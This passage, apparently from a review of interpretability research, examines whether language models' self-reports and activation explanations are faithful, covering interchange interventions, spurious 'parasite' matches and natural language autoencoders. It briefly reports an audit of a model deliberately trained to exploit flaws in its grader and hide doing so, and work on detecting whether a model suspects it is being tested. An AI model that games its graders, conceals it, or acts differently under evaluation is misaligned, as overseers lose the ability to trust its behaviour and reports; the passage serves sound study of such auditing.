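| LIT, trained to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which needs no such training | 38% | 27% |
| Original text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

In another experiment, the answering model had information that the model under study lacked, and it often used that information in its answers. A reader would have taken those answers as descriptions of the model under study.

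Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem with self-reports. In an earlier experiment, models had learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations, apparently by monitoring those activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial word vectors of the same inputs, before any layer had processed them, and the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

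If an outsider without access to the model's internals does as well as the model, the task doesn't require that access, but the model may still have used it. If the model does better, the strength of the evidence depends on how good the outsider was. Forced choices, for example, beat FastText but lost to the average of seven other models. Results across the field are mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

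### Subtracting what outsiders already know

Partial correlation estimates how closely a report and a model would still agree if what they share with an outsider's table were held constant. If r_MR is the correlation between the model's table and the report's, and r_MO and r_RO are their correlations with the outsider's, then

partial correlation = (r_MR − r_MO · r_RO) / √((1 − r_MO²)(1 − r_RO²)).

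In Lin's first sample, the speech-based geometry correlated at 0.42 with self-report and 0.68 with wording, and self-report correlated at 0.59 with wording. When we control for wording, the formula reduces the 0.42 to (0.42 − 0.68 × 0.59) divided by about 0.59, or 0.03, so nearly all the apparent agreement with self-report disappears.

The adjustment removes only what the outsider's table captures. If a report and a model each correlate at 0.8 with the facts about the items and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.64. Adjusting for a perfect record of the facts reduces this to 0, but adjusting for a table that itself correlates at only 0.8 with the facts leaves 0.39. A clearly positive partial correlation may therefore mean only that the evaluator measured common knowledge badly. Dujmović and colleagues add that researchers often don't know which shared features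 to adjust for, and they know of no statistical method that removes such confounds completely.

Adjusting can also remove too much. If a model arranges animals just as a textbook does, an accurate report that draws on its activations will get almost no credit. In some of Lin's simulations, an adjustment based on how each speaker's own scores varied during the interview reversed the sign of a real effect. A null result may reflect low statistical power. Lin's main test found no significant agreement beyond wording, but in simulations with 189 people, the test detected moderate structure only 15% of the time.

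### Items on which models differ

Another option is to test the report where this model differs from what outsiders expect. In the four-item example, the outsider's only error is placing B closer to D than to C. Access to the model could have helped only on that comparison, and the report contains the same error.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice of items can matter. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80% of questions, so predicting one model's correctness usually meant predicting the other's. When they tested the same classifiers only on questions that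 one model got right and the other got wrong, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

This experiment shows that a trained classifier can read private information from the activations, but not that the model can report it. The questions on which models disagree are also harder to predict, and an unusual distance between two activations may be specific to one prompt. An evaluator should therefore check that the unusual distance recurs in other contexts before counting its absence from a report as an error. Even then, success shows an advantage only over the outsiders included in the comparison.

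### Changing the model

Researchers can also create a fact about the model that nobody could guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had randomly drawn preferences about five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training data contained only the choices. The researchers used new choices to estimate the weight the models gave each attribute, then asked the models in separate conversations to report these weights.

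The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Answers from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. But Plunkett and colleagues caution that the models may have learned to describe themselves a certain way as they learned to choose that way, without inspecting the process behind their choices.

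Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found that a model's reports can fail to match its choices. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was learning, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report. Before any training on preferences, all but the smallest model they tested reported better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the reports.

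They also looked for grounding directly by estimating which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This suggests that accurate reports relied more on the weights that mattered for choosing. However, the researchers built all the accurate models on the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so other differences between the stages could have contributed.

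A model may also detect a change without identifying it. Singh and colleagues studied an experiment in which models report whether someone has altered their activations. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, and four open models often classified these trials as tampering with their activations. The models may have detected that something was unusual, whether it came from the prompt or from altered activations.

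Researchers could test a similarity report by using training to randomly rearrange a model's internal representations of some familiar words, checking that the distances between their activations have changed, and asking the model for new similarity ratings. If the new ratings matched the new distances, the match would be hard to explain by general knowledge. But it would provide little evidence about the model's ratings of other words, which could still come from general knowledge.

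## Does requiring the same response to interventions rule out spurious matches?

A score computed from recorded activations cannot show that a model uses the relation a report describes. In the four-item example, the report's rank correlation with the activations is 0.943 whether or not later layers use the vertical coordinate, because the calculation doesn't involve those layers.

Researchers can test a match by intervening, which means overwriting part of an activation while the model runs and letting the later layers continue from the altered values. Lindsey and colleagues' diagram for the capital of the state containing Dallas runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". If the diagram is right, replacing the activity that represents Texas with activity that represents California should change the answer to Sacramento. Someone who knows geography could draw the same diagram without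 looking inside the model, but the prediction would fail if the model had memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together.

### Preserving mechanisms

To test a report this way, an evaluator needs it to name variables and describe how each depends on the others, as a small algorithm does. Similarity ratings don't do this, so the test suits diagrams and step-by-step prose better. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such an algorithm correctly summarises a more detailed system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its central condition as

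τ(result of running the network after intervention i) = result of running the algorithm after intervention ω(i).

Here τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. The translation is then a homomorphism, like f in f(x ∗ y) = f(x) · f(y), but the operation it preserves is intervening and then running. The researcher changes the internal state directly, rather than comparing the effects of showing different images as in Kamitani's commuting square.

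The translation τ must also be surjective, meaning that every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this as essential to any kind of abstraction. Surjectivity prevents a report from adding states with no internal counterpart, like the invented fifth item that an embedding allowed. The report may still leave things out, since parts of the network need not correspond to anything in the algorithm.

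*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Researchers therefore usually also require each variable in the algorithm to have its own separate group of variables in the network. They call an algorithm that meets this requirement a constructive abstraction.

### An interchange intervention step by step

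In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. A report might describe a network's method as comparing the objects in the first pair (B₁), comparing those in the second pair (B₂), and then checking whether the two results agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand that is small enough to check this. It has four inputs, which we can take to be 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer computes

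h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Both h₁ and h₂ are 0 exactly when the first pair is equal. If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

where 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. (The published weights lack the minus sign before 0.99, but the network needs it to answer correctly when both pairs are unequal.)

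An interchange intervention copies part of the network's state from one run into another:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, such as (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs are equal, so the answer is yes, and all four hidden units are 0.
2. Run both on a source input, such as (1, 0, 0, 1). Both pairs are unequal, so the answer is again yes. The hidden units are (1, 0, 0, 1).
3. In the algorithm's base run, replace B₁ with its value from the source run, "unequal". B₂ is still "equal", so the algorithm's answer becomes no.
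4. In the network's base run, replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source run. The hidden units become (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output becomes 0.01, which means no.
5. Compare the two answers. Here they match.

Both original answers were yes, so the network did not reach "no" by copying the answer from the source run.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The network gives the predicted answer for all 256 ways to choose a base and a source from the 16 possible inputs. A report in which h₂ alone stores the first comparison would have an IIA of 69%. Even a unit with no effect on the output would score 50%, because half of the swaps leave B₁ unchanged.

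A match is less likely to happen by chance when a task has many possible answers. In an example from a Stanford AI Lab blog post, a network might compute 1 + 3 + 5 by first adding 1 and 3. If so, replacing that partial sum with 4 + 5 from another run should change the answer from 9 to 14. According to the post, a network can also answer every ordinary question correctly and still have imperfect IIA, because it computes the answers in a different way.

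An average can hide a consistent failure on one kind of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore tests swaps between every pair of sampled inputs in both directions and links two inputs only if both swaps succeed. An evaluator can then see which inputs the description holds for.

### Learning where the variables are

Trained networks rarely store one variable in one set of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a network checks whether two inputs are both 1, but stores them in coordinates rotated by 20°. Its two hidden units hold 0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 1.28 and 0.60 for (1, 1). If we try to change the first input from 0 to 1 by copying the first unit's value from the (1, 1) run, we get (1.28, 0.94), which no input produces, and the network wrongly outputs no. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the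 first coordinate and rotate back, we get (1.28, 0.60), and the network correctly outputs yes.

An alignment map generalises this procedure. It is an invertible function φ that turns an activation into a new list of numbers of the same length, in which each of the report's variables has its own entries. The new activation is

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_source)).

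Researchers usually learn φ from data with distributed alignment search. They keep the network's weights fixed, perform many swaps, and adjust φ until the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. They then measure IIA on swaps not used for training. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers found no sets of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but they found matching directions using only a rotation.

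The danger is that φ may perform part of the computation itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with two internal values, each 0 or 1. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal, and nothing else in the circuit uses it. D₂ records the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs and copies to its output. Suppose φ uses D₁ as B₁ and computes B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. B₂ will then always be correct for the second pair.

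With the same base and source as before, D₁ and D₂ both start at 1. Setting B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1 requires φ⁻¹ to change D₂ to 0 as well, so the answer becomes "no", as the algorithm predicts. IIA is 100% on all inputs, although the circuit never uses the first comparison to produce its answer.

### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is possible for practically any network and any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

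- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many, as with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

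Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. For example, they prove that if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations.

The proof builds a map φ that gives every activation new coordinates, chosen so that any one of them identifies the activation. Each coordinate then contains all the information about the input, including the value of any variable the algorithm might use. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ restores the original activation and the network produces its usual output.

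A swap between two different inputs produces a combination of coordinates that no single input has. There is no original activation to restore, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends the combination. We work out what the algorithm would answer and pick an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough of these, because uncountably many activations are suitable and there are only countably many combinations.

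The 16 inputs of the small equality task show how little this depends on the network's own method. If input number k has coordinates (k, k) and the first coordinate stands for B₁, swapping that coordinate between different inputs produces 240 mixed pairs, such as (3, 7). The map needs only a list that assigns an activation to each pair. Another list would work for an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first input. As with the relations in Newman's proof, we can construct the match after choosing the description, provided there are enough distinct activations.

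### High scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but not that it can be learned, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. For hierarchical equality, each of the four objects was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. Trained networks answered more than 99% of ordinary questions correctly. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm with two comparisons was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer stored the comparisons there. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about which layers stored the comparisons.

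The most complex maps achieved an IIA above 80% on new swaps even in networks with random weights that had never learned the task.

The second experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification. A sentence mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name using one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters.

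These random models don't solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. They can still score perfectly because every swap goes through the map, which can be trained until the swapped activations produce the right names. The 31-million and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task even after full training, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately than before training. A model can therefore reach perfect IIA with a flexible map even if it cannot do what the report describes.

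The maps notably failed for the algorithm that copies the first input. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although a perfect map should exist in theory. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their nonlinear maps were too small to find it. So limits on learning can block some spurious matches, but those limits depend on the evaluator's resources.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

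The most common response is to allow only linear maps. Each restriction amounts to an assumption about how the model encodes information:

| Permitted map | What it assumes about the model |
|---|---|
| A selection of neurons | Each variable has neurons of its own |
| A rotation | Each variable has directions of its own, at right angles to those of other variables |
| Any invertible linear map | Each variable has directions of its own, which may be slanted and scaled differently |
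| Any invertible map | A variable can take any form, including a curved one |

One argument for linear maps is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of an activation, so they can easily read information that lies along a direction. Researchers have also found linear directions for many variables, including sentiment, grammatical number and the states of board games. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's IIA rose with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model, as one would hope of a measure of what the model has learned. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map also partly learned the task.

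A linear map would miss any variable that the model stores nonlinearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. Even the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate as a whole. The evidence so far supports starting with linear maps, though researchers who mostly search with linear maps are also more likely to find linear variables.

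### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce spurious matches. Its example is a false rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose a model has one unit that is −2 for masculine subjects and +2 for feminine ones, but the rest of the model doesn't use this unit. Another unit is −1 for singular subjects, and the model outputs a plural verb whenever this second unit is above 0.

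"The man" then has the activation (−2, −1) and "the woman" has (2, −1). Suppose we copy the woman's position along the diagonal direction, in which both units increase equally, into the man's run. The man's activation moves by (2, 2) to (0, 1), and the model writes a plural verb, as the false rule predicts. Copying the man's position into the woman's run gives (0, −3) and a singular verb. Every swap matches the false rule's prediction, although gender has no effect on the model's verbs.

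Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs by the reported property and another along which moving the activation changes the output. They prove that if the inputs form tight enough groups, an invertible linear map can join the two directions even if the model never connects them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

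They found such features in real models. In Pythia-1b, rotations had some success with the false gender rule but couldn't match it consistently. Adding a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates made the swaps strongly effective in layers throughout the model.

In their other case, they tested whether Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying the 1, which an evaluator might easily believe. If it does, copying the absence of a carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. An earlier benchmark had found no rotation that worked, but the slightly more flexible maps worked.

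The researchers deleted the two directions they had found to check whether the model used them. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The directions could control the answer, but the model barely needed them to add correctly. This is strong evidence that the match was spurious, though not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for deleted parts. Claude described carrying the 1, although Anthropic's researchers had traced a different method. A report like that could pass an interchange test on Llama.

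A second check is to move activations to many points in the plane of the two directions and record the model's output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, ordinary singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, ordinary inputs lay together in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated those inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

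These checks still require judgement. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite feature as one that joins two directions that are causally independent in the model, but they acknowledge that independence is hard to define for a neural network. Researchers had already disagreed about a related case, where an intervention uses a direction that later layers ignore. Critics considered such an intervention an illusion, while defenders replied that it is not necessarily unfaithful.

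Another proposal restricts the algorithms instead of the maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends testing only structures that linguistic theory supports, such as rules of pronunciation or sentence structure. This would exclude the gender rule. But the proposal assumes that models use the structures human theories describe, which is doubtful when reports are meant to capture unfamiliar concepts. An equivalent restriction for arithmetic would also have allowed carrying the 1.

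### Trading accuracy against complexity

An evaluator can measure how complex a map has to be instead of fixing one kind of map. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only later. A simple map that succeeds is therefore better evidence than a complex one, because less of the match can be due to the map itself.

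This approach assumes that variables the model uses are easier to extract than variables an evaluator has invented. It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, and never agreed on an answer. Some measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, while others penalised probes with longer descriptions. The ranking can also depend on the measure of complexity, since a curve may be easy for one type of map to fit and hard for another.

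An evaluator can at least state which alignment map was used. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) evaluates an explanation together with the maps that translate its states and interventions. Similarly, an IIA of 95% for a report would mean little without the type and size of the alignment map.

### New inputs and untrained controls

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the 2025 theorem and grant that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm it covers, but they deny that all these algorithms explain the network equally well. A good explanation should also predict what the system does in cases nobody has examined. For example, if a child uses the two-comparison method to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down".

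The list of 240 combinations would fail such a test because it has no entry for a seventeenth input. Sutter and colleagues found the same weakness in a map learned for the Pythia task. IIA was low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The replies also cite a more positive result, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

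This test assumes that the model stores a variable the same way for familiar and new inputs. If it doesn't, a correct description could fail on the new ones. The new inputs must also differ enough from the familiar ones, or a spurious match could pass too. The scores above 80% for random networks came from swaps that were not used to train the maps, but the inputs were of the same kind as in training. Parasite features also worked on held-out examples, and the false gender rule would probably extend to new nouns if the model separates them by gender in the same way.

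As a further control, an evaluator can fit the same type of map to a copy of the model with random weights and give the report credit only for the difference in IIA. For indirect object identification, a report tested with the nonlinear maps would get no credit, because those maps already score 100% on the random copy. The control assumes that a random network contains the input but none of the reported mechanism, so any success on it must come from the map. It is less useful against parasite features, because training can create the two directions they need, one that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, without connecting them.

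## If the internal state can be rebuilt from a written report, is the report faithful?

The reconstruction test can score prose even when it doesn't define the variables that interchange interventions require, as most prose doesn't. One system writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A close reconstruction shows that the description carries a lot of information about the activation, but it doesn't show that the description is faithful, because false sentences can carry information too.

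### Translating activations into prose and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced Anthropic's version of this test in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description in a few short paragraphs.
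- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

If h is an activation, rescaled to length 1, and z is its description, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖².

The researchers need a warm start before they can minimise this loss, because an untrained verbalizer hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

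The two models then train together. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the descriptions that led to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the text readable by lowering the verbalizer's reward if its word choices drift too far from those it made after the warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

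Descriptions can score in this range without much detail. In the four-item example, suppose each description gives only an item's group, {A, B} or {C, D}. The reconstructor's best guess is then the midpoint of the group, (0.5, 0) or (4, 1). The squared errors add up to 2.5, compared with 15.75 for always guessing the average, so the FVE is 0.84 even though the descriptions of C and D are identical.

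That calculation used the original lengths. Rescaling every activation to length 1 removes further information, because B and C lie in the same direction from the origin and become the same point. A verbalizer would then score no higher for telling them apart. The test is therefore poorly suited to reports about distances. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of a model's representations.

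### Why swapped labels reconstruct just as well

Suppose a model has only two internal states, with an activation of +1 when it is about to refuse a request and −1 when it is about to comply.

| State | Activation | Honest code | Swapped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to refuse | +1 | "refuse" | "comply" |
| About to comply | −1 | "comply" | "refuse" |

A reconstructor trained with the honest code turns "refuse" into +1, and one trained with the swapped code turns "comply" into +1. Both pairs of models reconstruct every activation perfectly, although every description in the swapped code is false.

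The same trick works for any number of states. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and π any rearrangement of the texts they use. If we replace V(h) with π(V(h)) and have the new reconstructor undo the rearrangement before applying R, the result is

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

which is the original reconstruction. All 24 ways of giving the labels A to D to the four items therefore score the same. Perfect reconstruction requires only that different states get different texts. As in Newman's proof, the labels can be arbitrary as long as there are enough of them.

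*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares NLA training to a signalling game described by the philosopher David Lewis. A sender and a receiver succeed by coordinating, and a signal means whatever they have settled on. In real NLAs, however, words have meanings before training begins. The reconstructor is a copy of a model that already uses "refuse" in its ordinary sense, the warm start trains both models to use true summaries, and the penalty discourages later changes to what the words mean. So if the descriptions are true, that is largely because of the starting point.

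*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by training two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm-start summaries. Claude wrote its usual summaries for one NLA. For the other, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the text, such as that a Latin American textile art came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude then judged how many of the claims in each NLA's descriptions were true of the text.

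| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries almost caught up in FVE, while more than 99% of its claims remained false. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write only falsehoods, so the NLA was not a pure swapped code. This one true detail may account for much of its score, since another NLA, trained only on summaries of how the text ends, reached an FVE of 0.67.

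Training removes some kinds of irrelevant text. The researchers added the same sentence, a call to destroy Carthage, to every summary, and the verbalizer dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Descriptions have a maximum length, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false sentence that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so the same pressure does not remove it.

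### False details in Anthropic's explanations

Explanations from Anthropic's larger models are more accurate, but they still contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen NLA whose claims were 92% false.

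Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that every test of whether the explanations help an auditor improved early in training, but that long training can reduce performance on some of them. A rise in FVE is therefore poor evidence that an NLA has become more truthful.

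Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and treating them as hypotheses to check by other means. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring positions in a text, because such claims were more often true.

### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

Their most direct evidence that explanations can describe something real comes from an intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the line break, the explanation mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. To test this, they took three steps:

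1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added a scaled copy of this difference to the model's activation at the line break and let it finish the couplet.

When the difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit". The steering worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

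This experiment could detect a code in which words had swapped meanings. If "comply" stood for being about to refuse, changing "comply" to "refuse" in the description would push the model towards complying. The rhyme changed as the English words suggest, so the reconstructor mapped "mouse" to the meaning a reader would give it. The experiment does not test the other claims in the explanation, some of which described lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

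In a second experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit did not name any number. Steering with a random vector had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

### Do explanations contain more than the text?

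Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked several explanations against independent evidence. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, the model ignored a rigged calculator's result of 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a causal diagram like those of Lindsey and colleagues supported this.

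Their numerical tests are weaker evidence of access to the model's internals, because another language model could have answered most of the questions from the input text. They acknowledge this and use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

One audit examined a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned by training it to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it and to hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents that could read NLA explanations sometimes discovered this without seeing the training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained some of the hidden knowledge, and the explanations could have drawn on those weights as well as on the activation.

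*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. It uses twelve fine-tuned models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The verbalizers had never been trained on these models. At positions where the text was identical for all three secret words, explanations included the model's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text gave no clue to which secret word a model had, so the explanations must contain information from the activations.

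### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect's clothes well enough for the police to find the person but is wrong about what the suspect did.

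Their main example is an explanation that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish the true claim from the false one, because the two claims imply different effects on the model's answers.

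Šekrst and Geld argue that the rabbit experiment doesn't show that the reconstructor responds to descriptions of what a state does. In their view, "mouse" simply points to a different region of activation space. The researchers learned that this region affects the rhyme by steering the model and reading its output, without using the reconstruction score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones, though these trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that text improves reconstruction when it is close to the right activation, and that true claims are merely closer on average. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model itself, such as "the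 model is deciding to soften bad news".

Denamganaï tested a related distinction with one released NLA, using the reconstructor to pick which of two texts was closer to the original activation. It picked the activation's own explanation over explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It picked that explanation over a fluent alternative with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, over 35 comparisons. This is not clearly better than guessing, since the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. The experiment treats the verbalizer's original explanation as true, which is doubtful when so many details are false. Errors in that explanation would make it less likely to be picked.

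Šekrst and Geld show that a high score is not enough to verify a claim about what a state does. They do not show that such claims are usually false, and the reward experiment suggests some are useful. Their argument matters most where independent checks are hardest to find. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. They made prompts more or less realistic and steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and the explanations changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld respond that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

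Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, describes the core idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will take these explanations as testimony. They propose separating the part of each explanation that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does. To test a claim about what a state does, a researcher could edit the claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

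### Testing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applied the first half of this idea to the NLA that Anthropic's researchers had released for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto's reconstruction score is

(cosine with the right activation − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level),

where the chance level is the average cosine between reconstructions and mismatched activations. The NLA scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

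Another language model then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this lowers the score by more than a set threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. An editing model that Dingeto rejected often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

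The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the score is insensitive. In a control, it identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Also, if the explanation repeats a claim, changing one mention might not remove it. But even if the test missed three out of every four grounded claims, fewer than one in ten claims would be grounded.

To find out what the score does depend on, Dingeto altered whole explanations.

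| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
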